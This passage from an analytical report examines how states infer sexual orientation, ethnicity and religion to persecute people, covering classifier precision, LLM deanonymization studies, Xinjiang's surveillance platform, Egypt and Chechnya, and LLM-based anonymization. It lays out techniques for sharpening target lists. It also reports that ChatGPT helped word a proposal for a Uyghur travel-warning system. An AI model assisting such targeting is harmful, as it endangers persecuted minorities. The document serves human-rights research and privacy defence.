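In the whole population, the share of people who have the attribute and whom the classifier flags is p × α. The share whom it flags by mistake is (1 − p) × (1 − β). Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

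precision = pα / (pα + (1 − p)(1 − β))

This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose a country has a million adults, 5% of whom have the attribute, and a classifier correctly labels 90% of the people who have it and 90% of those who don't.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the attribute | 45,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
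| Do not have it | 95,000 | 855,000 | 950,000 |
| Total | 140,000 | 860,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier is right about nine people in ten, but only 45,000 of the 140,000 people it flags have the attribute, a precision of 32%. People without the attribute outnumber those with it 19 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces more false flags than there are people who have the attribute.

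Precision falls quickly as the attribute gets rarer. At a base rate of 4%, Gelman and colleagues' figure for gay Americans, the same classifier has a precision of 27%. At a base rate of 1%, which might be realistic for open or secret apostates in some countries, its precision is about 8%. Gelman and colleagues also calculate how accurate a classifier would have to be for most of its flags to be right. At a base rate of 4%, even one that identified every gay person would have to correctly classify about 96% of straight people.

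Human judges do much worse. Gelman's blog post *How accurate is your gaydar?* quotes the psychologist Sanjay Srivastava, who assumed a typical laboratory accuracy of 65% and a base rate of 5%, and calculated that a judgment of "gay" would be right 9% of the time. A commenter objected that a worldly person does vastly better. Gelman replied that accuracy depends heavily on how much information the judge has, and that people in these experiments saw or heard very little of those they judged. The objection matters here because an authority with years of someone's messages and movements has far more to go on than a student looking at a photograph.

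The 90% in the example is also higher than the best published result for faces. Wang and Kosinski's 0.91 for men with five photographs is an AUC. Calling Bullshit's *Machine learning about sexual orientation?* (2017) says they describe it "not-quite-accurately" as accuracy. If the scores of gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.91 means classifying about 83% of each group correctly. At a base rate of 5%, that gives a precision of about 20%.

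Hiding lowers the classifier's precision as well as its recall. Suppose gay men in a hostile country avoid the usual signs so well that the classifier finds only 30% of them, while it still flags 10% of straight men. In a population of a million, it would flag 15,000 people correctly and 95,000 wrongly, a precision of 14%. The men who hid successfully would be safer, but anyone on the list would be even more likely to be there by mistake.

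### Adding a second source

An authority can improve the list by requiring two sources to agree. Suppose it has a second classifier that uses phone locations instead of writing and is also right about 90% of each group. The location classifier also flags 40,500 of the 45,000 people whom the writing classifier flagged correctly, and 9,500 of the 95,000 flagged by mistake. The list shrinks to 50,000 names, and 81% of them are correct.

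The same result can be calculated with odds, as with Likes. The odds start at 1 to 19, and each flag multiplies them by nine (90% divided by 10%). One flag makes them 9 to 19 (32%) and two make them 81 to 19 (81%). A third would raise the probability to about 97%. But each source misses some people, so requiring a flag from every source lowers recall from 90% with one source to 81% with two and 73% with three.

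This assumes that the sources make their mistakes independently, meaning that the location classifier is no more likely to flag a straight man whom the writing classifier wrongly flagged than any other straight man. If the location classifier repeated every flag, right or wrong, precision would stay at 32%. If it repeated half of the mistakes and confirmed 90% of the correct flags, the list would contain 40,500 correct names and 47,500 wrong ones, a precision of 46%.

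Different sources often make the same errors because they rely on the same stereotype. Gelman and colleagues point out that people readily notice when someone is untypical of their gender, but that how this relates to sexual orientation is unclear. Their example is metrosexual men (straight men who take unusual care over their appearance), whom others may take for gay. Such a man might have a neat beard, like the "wrong" singers, and spend his evenings at the theatre. A face classifier, a model of his Likes and a suspicious neighbour could all flag him. An official would count three pieces of evidence, although all three might reflect only that he doesn't fit the local idea of a man.

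Sources can also be connected more directly. An informer may be repeating a rumour the police have already recorded, and two LLMs trained on similar text probably share some of its prejudices. To find out how far the errors overlap, an authority would need a group of people whose orientation it knew for certain, including people who hide it. Without such a group, it could easily believe its list was 81% right when it was 46% right.

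### Short lists

Someone using a classifier can act on only the highest-scoring people instead of everyone it flags. Wang and Kosinski examined the top of such a ranking by simulating a group of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, a proportion close to some estimates for the United States. They drew the men from those in their dating-site sample who had at least five photographs, and ranked them by their face classifier's score.

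| Men with the highest scores | Gay | Straight | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 13% |
| Top 30 | 23 | 7 | 77% | 33% |
| Top 100 | 47 | 53 | 47% | 67% |

Gelman and colleagues write that neither Wang and Kosinski's results nor an earlier experiment with human judges suggests that more than half of the people flagged in the general population would be gay. This is true of the list of 100, but not of the two shorter lists. They also criticise such experiments for using samples that are half gay. The simulation resolves that problem, and Gelman and colleagues accept that a model built on an evenly split sample can be adjusted to a realistic base rate.

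Their criticism of who was in the sample is harder to answer. The simulation changed the proportion of gay men, but these men were still not hiding that they were gay. Gelman and colleagues suspect that many of the noticeable differences are signals that gay people choose to send to each other, and a man in hiding may send them only where he feels safe. The top ten is also a very small group, so a tool that was right 70% of the time would still get nine or more of the ten names right about once in seven tries.

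Despite these doubts, the simulation shows that a persecutor willing to miss most of the group can get a mostly correct list, even though mass screening with the same tool would mostly accuse the wrong people. Such a list could still be long. If the proportions held in a city with a million men, the top 1% would be 10,000 names, about 9,000 of them correct.

Gelman and colleagues recommend a third category for cases where a classifier is unsure, because forcing every person into one of two groups hides the uncertainty. This is good advice for research, but a persecutor who adopted it and acted only on the confident cases would also get a more accurate list.

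Another way to raise precision is to screen a group in which the attribute is more common. If 30% of an arrested man's close friends are gay, the classifier from the first example, which correctly classifies 90% of those who are gay and 90% of those who aren't, would have a precision of 79% among them. Police can also apply this principle without a classifier. A transgender woman from Jordan told Human Rights Watch that officers went through her WhatsApp chats looking for friends who might also be LGBT, according to The Record. The German detectives did the same when they copied names from address books.

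### Whether inaccuracy makes a tool harmless

If two out of three names on a list are wrong, the list may be less useful to police, and so less harmful, where a state needs proof before it can punish. Checking the names also takes time. A force that could question 1,000 people a month would need nearly twelve years to check 140,000.

But a force with limited time would start with the highest scores, where the list is most accurate. Even if it picked names at random from the full list, one in three people it questioned would have the attribute, compared with one in twenty if it stopped people at random, so the tool would make the search about six times as efficient.

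The argument also assumes that the police mind being wrong, but they may not, since the person they arrest is the one who suffers for the mistake. According to Human Rights Watch (2020), Egyptian security forces routinely pick people off the streets based solely on their gender expression. The New Arab's *LGBTQ activists subjected to ‘forced virginity exams’ in Egypt* reports that, in the cases Human Rights Watch documented, police had detained five men for what the authorities called "feminine and gay gestures". Nobody knows what share of men who make such gestures are gay, and the police evidently did not need to know. A computer's score is unlikely to be worse evidence than gestures, and it would look more scientific.

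An investigation may not correct a mistaken flag. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that security forces in Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Tunisia use digital targeting to "gather and create evidence" for prosecutions. If officers can create the evidence, a doubtful flag is enough to choose a victim, and a conviction is weak evidence that the flag was right. Testing the classifier against such convictions would overstate its accuracy.

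A straight man on the list can say very little in his defence. Marriage does not clear him, because some gay men have had relationships with women under social pressure to marry, as UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, notes in its *Guidelines on International Protection No. 9* (2012). According to the same guidelines, failing to marry and have children can also attract suspicion. If the list records only names, an official who reads it later cannot tell a man with a score of 0.3 from one with a score of 0.9.

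Some of the harm comes before any arrest. Whatever his orientation, a man who knows that the police use such a tool and that it makes mistakes has reason to change how he dresses, whom he meets and what he reads.

Refugee law has long recognised that people can be persecuted for a characteristic they don't have. Article 10 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1347* (2024), which has applied since 1 July 2026, lists the reasons for persecution that can make someone a refugee. According to the text from the Council of the European Union, it is "irrelevant whether the applicant actually possesses" the characteristic, as long as the persecutor attributes it to them. This rule covers religion, race, nationality and sexual orientation. UNHCR takes the same view, and adds that men and women who don't fit stereotypes of appearance or role may be at risk because others take them to be gay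 or transgender.

American law reached a similar position in *Kwasi Amanfi v. John Ashcroft* (2003), the case of an asylum seeker who said his persecutors believed he was homosexual. The immigration service's general counsel had accepted "imputed" membership of a social group ten years earlier, but the service had never made it a binding rule. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, did not wait for one and accepted that persecution for belonging to a group can support an asylum claim even when the persecutor is wrong about the victim's membership.

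People can be in danger even when nobody mistakes them for LGBTIQ. EUAA's *Jurisprudence on LGBTIQ Applicants in International Protection* (2025), a survey of cases by the EU's asylum agency, mentions courts protecting lawyers who faced serious harm at home for defending LGBTIQ clients. A model that uses contacts as proxies could easily flag such a lawyer because their phone is full of gay clients' numbers.

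These rules help only people who manage to leave, and applicants must still show that someone attributes the characteristic to them. A man whose neighbours denounced him can describe what they said, but a man placed on a secret list because of a score may have no evidence to show a court, and may not know that he is in danger until he goes home.

Inaccuracy is therefore a poor reason to object to these tools. A developer could respond by improving the classifier, which would misidentify fewer straight men but expose more gay men.

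### Putting a name to an account

Police can do little with a guess about the author of pseudonymous posts until they know who the author is. Identifying the author used to take a skilled investigator hours, which in practice protected most people.

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how much of this work a model can now do. They selected 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew their real names. An LLM then removed names, links and other direct identifiers from each user's writing. The researchers gave an AI agent a summary of what remained and let it search the web for the author.

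The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 (67%). It gave a wrong name for 25 and no name for 86, so its precision was 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes. To make misuse harder, Lermen and colleagues do not publish the agent or its exact instructions.

They also tested the reverse problem, in which someone knows a person's real identity and wants to find their pseudonymous account. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the matching accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. Their method first uses an LLM to summarise what each person reveals about themselves, then runs a search that compares the summaries and produces a shortlist. A model then reasons about which candidate fits best, and a confidence score determines whether to accept the match or abstain.

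At 99% precision, the method found 45.1% of the accounts. An older technique, developed to link anonymous Netflix film ratings to public profiles elsewhere, found 0.1%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Lermen and colleagues had to adapt the older technique from tables of ratings to jobs, cities and schools. But their search stage alone found only 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from the reasoning stage, in which a model compared the candidates.

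A larger pool of candidates offers only limited protection. At 90% precision, the method found 68% of the accounts when there were 1,000 candidates and 55% when there were 89,000. Extrapolating the trend to a million candidates gives about 45%.

What people write about matters more. In another test, the researchers tried to match Reddit users' posts in a general film forum with the same users' posts in smaller film forums, using only their opinions of films. At 99% precision, the method matched 2.8% of users. At 90% precision, it matched 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both the general and smaller forums, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Someone who writes only about films is therefore fairly hard to trace at first, but becomes easier to trace as they discuss more of the same films in both. The test linked accounts to each other, not to names, but one of a person's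 accounts may carry their name.

Lermen and colleagues warn that the Hacker News profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and they probably write more freely about their work than people who are. A smaller test used interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published in redacted form. Of 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent apparently identified nine correctly and two wrongly, but the researchers had to judge the matches by hand and could not be sure of them. Scientists also publish their work under their own names, which gives an agent something to match the interviews against.

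The researchers argue that harder profiles should lower recall without making wrong guesses more common, so a confident match could still be trusted. But precision depends on the number of correct guesses as well as wrong ones. If the agent had correctly named only 23 of the 338 people and still named 25 wrongly, its precision would have been 48%. Precision also depends on the base rate, because many pseudonymous authors have no matching profile. Lermen and colleagues include this in a version of the precision formula, and report that their method could still find at least 9% of the matchable users at 90% precision if only one user in 10,000 had a match.

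That last figure deserves little weight. With matches so rare, 90% precision allows only about one false match for every million users who have no true match. The researchers tested 5,000 such users, far too few to establish a rate that low. A single false match among them would have lowered the estimated precision to about 4%.

A wrong name endangers someone who didn't write the posts. The author may be a gay man, but the police go to someone else with a similar job in the same city, who has never visited the forum and cannot explain the posts. Errors in the guess and in the name also compound. If 32% of guesses about authors and 90% of names are correct, only about 29% of the people on the resulting list have the attribute. If an operator keeps only the most confident cases, with 90% of guesses and 99% of names correct, about 89% of the people listed have it.

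## How states have used attribute detection against minorities

China's campaign against the Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims of Xinjiang, a region in its north-west, is the best-documented case of a state using automated tools against a minority. The campaign intensified in late 2016. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cites credible estimates that the authorities held up to a million of the region's 13 million Turkic Muslims in "political education" camps. The police usually had people's names and ethnicity from the start, so they seldom had to work out who was behind a pseudonym.

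Accounts of surveillance in Xinjiang often fail to distinguish between records of people's ethnicity, cameras that label faces as Uyghur and a police platform that flags suspicious behaviour. The evidence for these varies in quality. A patent shows only that a company described an idea, and a test report shows only that a function ran. A tender shows that an authority wanted to buy something. Only police records or witnesses can show that officers acted on a system's output.

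### Ethnicity on the identity card

China assigns each citizen to one of 56 official ethnic groups and prints the group on the identity card. An officer can find out whether someone is Uyghur by reading the card or looking up its number, much as guards at Rwandan roadblocks checked ethnicity on paper cards. This works even if a Uyghur man has shaved off his beard and speaks perfect Mandarin.

ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) describes Vera Zhou, a University of Washington student who belongs to the Hui, a Chinese Muslim group. In black clothes and oversized sunglasses, she could pass as Han, the country's majority. When she left her own police precinct, she would pretend to have forgotten her ID card and act like a rich student who couldn't be bothered with security checks. In the summer of 2019, she forgot to pretend at a shopping mall. She put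 her card on the scanner and looked into the camera, an alarm sounded, and guards pulled her aside. Police records listed her as a former camp detainee who needed permission to go to the mall.

Her appearance could mislead a guard about her ethnicity, but once she scanned her card, the system could identify her as Hui without having to infer it.

### Cameras that label faces as Uyghur

Police can't check the identity card of everyone in a crowd, but several Chinese companies have developed Uyghur face detection, software that judges from a picture of a face whether the person is Uyghur. *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (Healy, 2021) distinguishes this from face recognition, which matches a face to a particular person. Ethnicity detection sorts faces into groups and needs its own training data, probably thousands of Uyghur faces labelled by hand. Conor Healy,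 who works for IPVM, an American research outlet that covers the surveillance industry, wrote the report for the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London.

Police in China asked for face recognition that could identify Uyghurs. In December 2017 IPVM found a draft standard from the Ministry of Public Security that listed "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur" among the attributes a face recognition system should report. The ministry never published the draft, but a national standard from the same year specified "ethnicity" without naming a group. Such standards are officially recommendations, though a supplier of the standards told customers to treat them as mandatory. Some tenders named Uyghurs explicitly. Yulin, a city in the southern region of Guangxi, wanted a system that could tell Uyghur from Han faces. Suqian, in the eastern province of Jiangsu, wanted one that would check pictures of passers-by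 for age, gender, glasses and whether they were Uyghur.

Both cities are far from Xinjiang, where such an alarm would be less useful. In the south of Xinjiang, most people are Uyghur, so it would go off all day. In Jiangsu it might go off rarely enough for officers to respond, but most alarms would be false because so few passers-by are Uyghur. Suppose one passer-by in 10,000 is Uyghur and the software labels 99% of each group correctly. Among a million passers-by, it would flag 99 of the 100 Uyghurs and 9,999 other people, so about 1% of its flags would be correct. Officers could still use it to narrow the crowd, then check the ethnicity recorded on each person's identity card. Healy gives no error rates for any of the products, but quotes a guide from the cloud company Kingsoft in which the software labels a sample face Uyghur with 48.7% confidence.

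The documents on the best-known vendors prove different things.

| Company | Document | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Hikvision | Product description of a camera, found in November 2019 | The company advertised Uyghur detection |
| Dahua | Company document on police software, December 2019 | The software could send police "real-time Uyghur warnings" |
| Huawei and Megvii | Joint test report, January 2018 | A "Uyghur alarm" passed a test on Huawei equipment |
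| Huawei | Patent application, July 2018 | The company described sorting passers-by into Han and Uyghur |
| Megvii | Patent application, June 2019 | The company described a classifier with labels including Han and Uyghur |

Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance equipment, later admitted that it had offered minority recognition but said it had dropped the feature. It says it neither controls nor knows how customers in Xinjiang use its technology. Healy doubts this because Hikvision builds, finances and operates some of the systems itself under multi-year contracts, including one in Pishan County that runs until 2040. Dahua has denied developing products that target any ethnic group, but the developer's guide on its website listed a Uyghur/non-Uyghur function. The company deleted the guide after IPVM drew attention to it.

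Huawei told IPVM that Huawei's report was "simply a test" and that the software had seen no real use, according to IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020). IPVM asked how Huawei could be certain but records no answer. Huawei later added that it does not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group. The patent application doesn't directly contradict this, because companies patent many things they never sell. Megvii said its products were not designed to label ethnic groups but would not discuss the document on the record. China's Foreign Ministry called the reporting "purely slander" and said facial recognition in the country did not target any particular group.

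The online company Alibaba also listed "Is [the face] Uyghur?" among the functions of a service for moderating pictures and videos. It admitted developing the function but said no customer had used it.

IPVM counts a dozen police departments that have deployed Uyghur detection, so the technology has gone beyond patents and tests. But neither IPVM nor Healy describes anyone police stopped or detained because a camera labelled them Uyghur. Even if this happened often, victims would have trouble proving it, since officers have no reason to tell them what set off the alarm.

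Cameras can also identify members of a minority without classifying faces by ethnicity. In Moyu County, Xinjiang, Hikvision won a $46 million contract that required face recognition cameras at the entrance of each of the county's 967 mosques. With ordinary face matching, such cameras could produce a list of everyone who attends, using mosque attendance as a proxy for religious practice.

### The police platform in Xinjiang

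The evidence that a system contributed to detentions is strongest for the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which a subsidiary of the state-owned military contractor CETC supplied to the Xinjiang police. IJOP collects information on everyone in the region and flags people whose behavior the authorities consider suspicious, which doesn't require inferring ethnicity.

Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app that officers use with the platform and had Cure53, a Berlin security firm, reverse-engineer it. The platform collects information from cameras, checkpoints and devices that log nearby phones, and from records of deliveries, electricity use and visits to petrol stations. Officials enter more by hand in the app, which asks for a person's height, blood type, car colour, religious and political status, and use of any of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp. Since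 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 officials to visit people regularly, and families apparently cannot refuse the visits.

The platform then sends officers "investigative missions". It may flag people for using a phone registered to someone else, using more electricity than normal or leaving their home area without permission. An officer visits the person or their relatives, asks a set list of questions, may search the phone, and reports whether the person seems suspicious. A made-up mission left in the app's code describes a suspect who has often been in "inappropriate locations" and shows "strong religiousness". This is attribute inference, with places and perhaps clothes used as proxies for religious devotion.

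Most of the rules appear to be simple, such as investigating a driver who isn't the car's registered owner. Human Rights Watch could not determine how much the central system used more advanced analysis, because it examined only the app and never logged in. It asked CETC about the platform and got no reply.

A leaked police bulletin, published in translation by the Tunisian news site Inkyfada (2019), shows what happened to people after the platform flagged them. It covers one week in June 2017 in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang, when the platform reported 24,412 suspicious people. The table gives the figures by prefecture. The number flagged in Aksu or another prefecture must be wrong, because the column adds up to 200 more than the total.

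| Prefecture | Flagged | Sent to "education and training" | Criminally detained | Share detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashgar | 16,354 | 11,165 | 0 | 68% |
| Hotan | 3,282 | 2,475 | 542 | 92% |
| Kizilsu | 2,596 | 737 | 85 | 32% |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 1,306 | 79 | 58% |

Officials put another 2,096 people under preventive surveillance and listed 5,508 as cases they could not deal with for the time being, according to The Irish Times' *China Cables*. The newspaper concludes that officials thought almost everyone flagged deserved detention. This is true only if the 5,508 were awaiting detention, since about two-thirds of those flagged had been detained. The differences between prefectures suggest that local officials had a great deal of discretion. A person the platform flagged in Hotan was nearly three times as likely to be detained as one flagged in Kizilsu.

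A second leak shows why individuals were detained. Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed the Aksu List, a spreadsheet of more than 2,000 people whom the platform had apparently flagged and officials had then sent to camps. Relatives abroad recognised 18 names on it. One woman, Ms. T, was listed for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls in March 2017 from a foreign number, which her sister answered when researchers rang it.

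Officials detained people on the list for studying the Quran without permission, wearing a veil or a long beard, visiting Turkey, or repeatedly switching off their phones. One man had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s. Most people were on the list because of whom they knew, called, travelled with or were related to. About 10% of the entries mentioned terrorism or extremism, and four in five of those people were only related to someone who had been detained for it or had shared forbidden material.

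Human Rights Watch is confident that everyone on the list is Uyghur, although most of the app's rules do not mention ethnicity or religion. Uyghurs make up about 80% of the population in that part of Aksu, so if the selection had ignored ethnicity, about 400 of the 2,000 people listed should have belonged to other groups. Either the platform also used recorded ethnicity or officials let non-Uyghurs go, so the flag only determined which Uyghurs were detained.

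An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that "there were quotas for arrests in all the locales". To fill them, officers detained drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours, and called them extremists. Later, tired officials began asking leading questions. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they asked whether he had been working in the fields, and if he said yes, they recorded that everything was fine. The platform generated more checks than the staff could handle, and some people probably stayed free as a result.

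The Intercept (2021) obtained a police database from the region that holds millions of text messages, call records and contact lists, as well as banking records. It shows that police had flagged former residents as terrorists after they sought asylum abroad. Unlike a tender, these files come from daily police work.

The Chinese government rejects this account. Its embassy in London called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news", according to ICIJ, the journalists' consortium that coordinated reporting on the bulletin. The embassy said Xinjiang had no detention camps, only vocational training centres set up to prevent terrorism. But the two leaks are consistent with each other, and the government has not explained how relatives abroad could recognise their family members in an invented list.

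### Purchases since 2020 and the ethnic unity law

The leaked lists end in the late 2010s, so evidence for later years comes mainly from purchasing records. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the Washington research group C4ADS, uses about 346,000 purchasing records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. The Xinjiang records run from September 2020 to April 2025.

C4ADS looked for surveillance contracts by searching for 165 Chinese terms, such as "facial recognition" and "big data", and flagged only records that contained at least two, since a single term might appear in an order for school computers. This left 368 contracts in Xinjiang, according to *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026). Police bureaus were the named buyer in 55 (15%). Kondi describes the police as the primary buyers of surveillance equipment, which can still be true if the other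 contracts are spread across many agencies. The police have also been acquiring AI tools for biometric identification.

*How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) reports that the procurement records include a phrase for identifying "non-Han persons" with a separate alarm. So the records still mentioned ethnicity detection after the companies' denials. Neither Tatlow and Feng nor Kondi's summary gives the number of contracts for such alarms, and a contract would not show whether police switched one on.

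C4ADS warns that the authorities may not publish their most sensitive contracts and that comparisons between regions are only indicative. Buying equipment also does not prove that the system works. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), an analysis of some 76,000 procurement notices from across China, found that coordination between the cameras and other tools was "partial at best". The purchases have continued despite sanctions on several of the manufacturers. Large domestic suppliers now carry out most of the work, though C4ADS (2026) found that American and Taiwanese technology still reaches the surveillance infrastructure.

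The platform may have spread to Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, the region with China's highest concentration of Hui Muslims. Human Rights Watch found a January 2020 procurement document for CETC to build a system of the same name there for about $43 million. It is unclear how police use the system there.

China's Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress, in force since 2026, deals mostly with language, schooling and loyalty. It promotes Mandarin and calls for parents to teach their children to love the Communist Party. People abroad can face legal consequences under it for undermining ethnic unity. Existing detection tools are enough to make the law dangerous, because a platform that already flags unauthorised study of the Quran could as easily flag lessons in the Uyghur language. The law also gives officials more reasons to treat such behaviour as disloyal.

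### Requests to commercial chatbots

In an October 2025 threat report, OpenAI said it had banned ChatGPT accounts that appeared to be linked to Chinese government entities. One user had asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare travel bookings with police records and warn the police when Uyghurs or other people they considered high-risk were travelling.

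ChatGPT helped word a proposal for the system. It did not analyse any bookings or decide who was Uyghur, and OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone had built the system. Such a system would hardly need AI to recognise Uyghurs, because Chinese travellers book trains and flights with their identity number, which a database could use to look up each passenger's recorded ethnicity.

Another user asked for promotional material and a project plan for a tool that would scan social networks, including X and Facebook, for political, ethnic and religious content. OpenAI could not verify whether a government body used it. Other users asked who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government, or who had organised a petition in Mongolia, and the models returned only public information. In an earlier case, from February 2025, users used ChatGPT to debug code for a social media monitoring tool,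 though the tool seemed to run on other companies' models.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, announces bans on two clusters of accounts for covert propaganda rather than attribute detection. One cluster produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Its users were trying to sway American opinion, which does not require identifying particular people.

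These cases say more about what officials or contractors wanted than about what they could do. They also cover only one provider's customers.

### Entrapment in Egypt and phone searches in Chechnya

Egyptian police have tracked down gay men with very little technology. Egypt has no law that names homosexuality, but prosecutors use a 1961 law against "debauchery". Officers pose on dating apps as men looking for company and arrange meetings, where colleagues make the arrests. In 2023 the BBC reported on police transcripts in which officers pressed reluctant users to meet them and steered the chats towards sex or money, and these chats then served as evidence.

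No one has to infer the man's orientation in such a case, because he discloses it to someone he thinks is safe. Coming to the meeting also lets police identify him. They then search his phone for more evidence and names.

The 2017 purge of gay men in Chechnya, a mostly Muslim republic in southern Russia, seems to have begun with a phone search. Police detained a man on suspicion of taking drugs, looked through his phone and found intimate pictures and the contact details of other gay men. They rounded up those men, searched their phones and tortured them for more names. Novaya Gazeta, a Russian newspaper, reported in April 2017 that police had detained more than a hundred men and that at least three had died. A spokesman for Ramzan Kadyrov, Chechnya's leader, denied the report and claimed that there were no gay men in the republic to arrest.

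Automation would reduce the labour both methods require. A chatbot could take over an officer's conversations with targets. A seized phone may hold years of messages, more than any interrogator will read, but an LLM could read and translate them all and rank the owner's contacts by how likely each is to be gay. It could also flag men whom the owner never named or suspected of being gay. Some of these men would be straight, for the reasons that make short lists wrong. The Chechen police also took little care to avoid targeting straight men.

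The official in Xinjiang who waved villagers through was exhausted. A model doing the same checks would not get tired and would be unlikely to let anyone off out of conscience. But it would not provide more cells or interrogators, so a force that already has more names than it can handle would gain little from a longer list.

### Identifying a face and classifying it

In June 2025, the news site 404 Media revealed that US immigration agents use an app called Mobile Fortify, which people sometimes mention together with the Chinese cameras but which works differently. An agent points a phone at someone's face, and the app compares the face with photographs the government already holds, many from border crossings. It can return the person's name, date of birth and nationality, and whether there is a deportation order against them.

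The app identifies a person by finding their record and reads their immigration status from it, whereas a Uyghur detector classifies a face without identifying the person. When identification fails, someone is matched to another person's record. 404 Media reported in January 2026 that agents had scanned one woman twice and received two different names. A classifier's error puts someone in the wrong group, and there may be no record to show the mistake.

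An agent can still classify someone before taking out the phone. In September 2025 the US Supreme Court suspended an order that had barred agents around Los Angeles from detaining people solely because of their apparent ethnicity, their Spanish or accented English, their job or their location. An agent who scans a man because he looks Latino has classified him by eye, and the app only identifies him. An audit of the app's matches would not show how agents chose whom to scan.

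### Recorded and inferred attributes

No count exists of how many people states have persecuted on the basis of an inferred attribute. In the best-documented cases, police mostly learned the attribute without inferring it. Xinjiang's police had ethnicity on file, Egyptian police got men to disclose their sexual orientation, and Chechen police took names from phones and from men under torture. Inference mattered most in Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which used simple rules to guess which members of a known minority were devout or disloyal. Those guesses helped send more than 15,000 people to camps in a single week.

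The available evidence probably understates how often states use ethnicity detection. Leaked lists include only the reasons that officials wrote down, which may omit a camera's ethnicity classification. Vendors have deleted documents, and police do not publish the alerts they receive. But even if detection is more common than the evidence suggests, a state that prints ethnicity on every identity card can usually identify minorities without it.

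Few states have records of people's sexual orientation or loss of faith. The police in Egypt and Chechnya had to find gay men one at a time, through apps, phones or friends, and a man was hard to find if he stayed off the apps and his details weren't in other men's phones. A model that can infer these attributes from ordinary data would give the police information that no register now provides.

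## Altering text, images and data to block inference

People who want to post without revealing a sensitive attribute can change the text first, and companies can do the same to their records before sharing them. The usual software blanks out names, places, dates and numbers, but many of the cues that reveal an attribute fall outside these categories.

Staab and colleagues tested such software in 2023 on the Reddit profiles from which GPT-4 had inferred people's ages and cities. They used Microsoft's Azure Language Service to detect every location, organisation, person (including words such as "husband"), event, date, age, number and sum of money, and replace it with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only from about 86% to 55%. Accuracy fell most, by 41 percentage points, for the attributes that were easiest for human readers to find, and by less than eight points for the hardest.

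*Language Models Are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a clue the software misses because there is no place name to blank out. A commenter finds the "left shark thing" hilarious and recalls walking over to see it live after final exams. The left shark was a dancer at the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, so the commenter probably lived there.

Later tools share this weakness. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve of them on texts about 100 invented Americans. Each text conveyed five facts, such as race, occupation or marital status, which GPT-4.1 tried to recover. In texts that only implied the facts, the researchers counted a person as re-identified if fewer than five people in the United States were likely to share the recovered facts. This happened for 32% of people without anonymization and 28% on average with it.

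Many people at risk don't write in American English, and some tools work worse outside it. Chew, Yao and colleagues adapted the test to Malaysia in *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026). When texts stated the facts openly, OpenAI's Privacy Filter left 39% of people re-identifiable in Malaysian English and 63% in Bahasa Malaysia. Microsoft's Presidio destroyed most of the wording in Bahasa Malaysia and still left 40% re-identifiable. Two anonymizers built on an LLM, Claude Haiku 4.5, left 23% to 29% re-identifiable in both languages.

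### Adversarial anonymization

An LLM that can infer an attribute can also help to hide it, because it can report which words gave the attribute away. Adversarial anonymization, as Staab and colleagues designed it, works as follows:

1. A model reads the text and guesses each attribute on a list chosen in advance.
2. It explains which words and phrases led to each guess.
3. A second model, or the same one with different instructions, rewrites those passages and leaves the rest alone.
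4. The process repeats with the new version. Neither model sees earlier versions, since a real attacker would see only the final post.
5. It stops when the first model can no longer infer any of the attributes, or after a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose the man who writes about films under a pseudonym wants to hide that he is gay. He has written: "Saw it with Daniel on Friday. He cried at the end, and I spent the credits inventing reasons why I still haven't brought a girl home to my mother."

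In the first round, the model guesses that the author is a gay man, citing Daniel, the tears and the missing girlfriend. The rewriter produces: "Saw it with someone on Friday. They cried at the end, and I spent the credits inventing excuses for my family." In the second round, the model is less confident but makes the same guess, because the author doesn't give the companion's sex and has something to explain to his family. The rewriter then produces: "Saw it on Friday. The ending is very sad, and I was too distracted to read the credits." The model now finds no clues and the process stops, but the text has lost the joke and any mention of Daniel.

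*AgentStealth* (2025) describes a real run of this kind, in which the attribute to hide was relationship status. The first rewrite failed. The second removed subtler hints, such as shared pleasures and possessive wording, and succeeded.

At the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025, Staab and colleagues reported testing 13 models as anonymizers on 426 of the shorter Reddit profiles, with GPT-4 as the final attacker. GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the attributes from the original comments and 66.3% after Azure had processed them. When GPT-4 also did the rewriting, it inferred 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. Without the explanations, five rounds of rewriting by GPT-4 protected the text less than two rounds with them. A model that only paraphrased the comments gave little protection.

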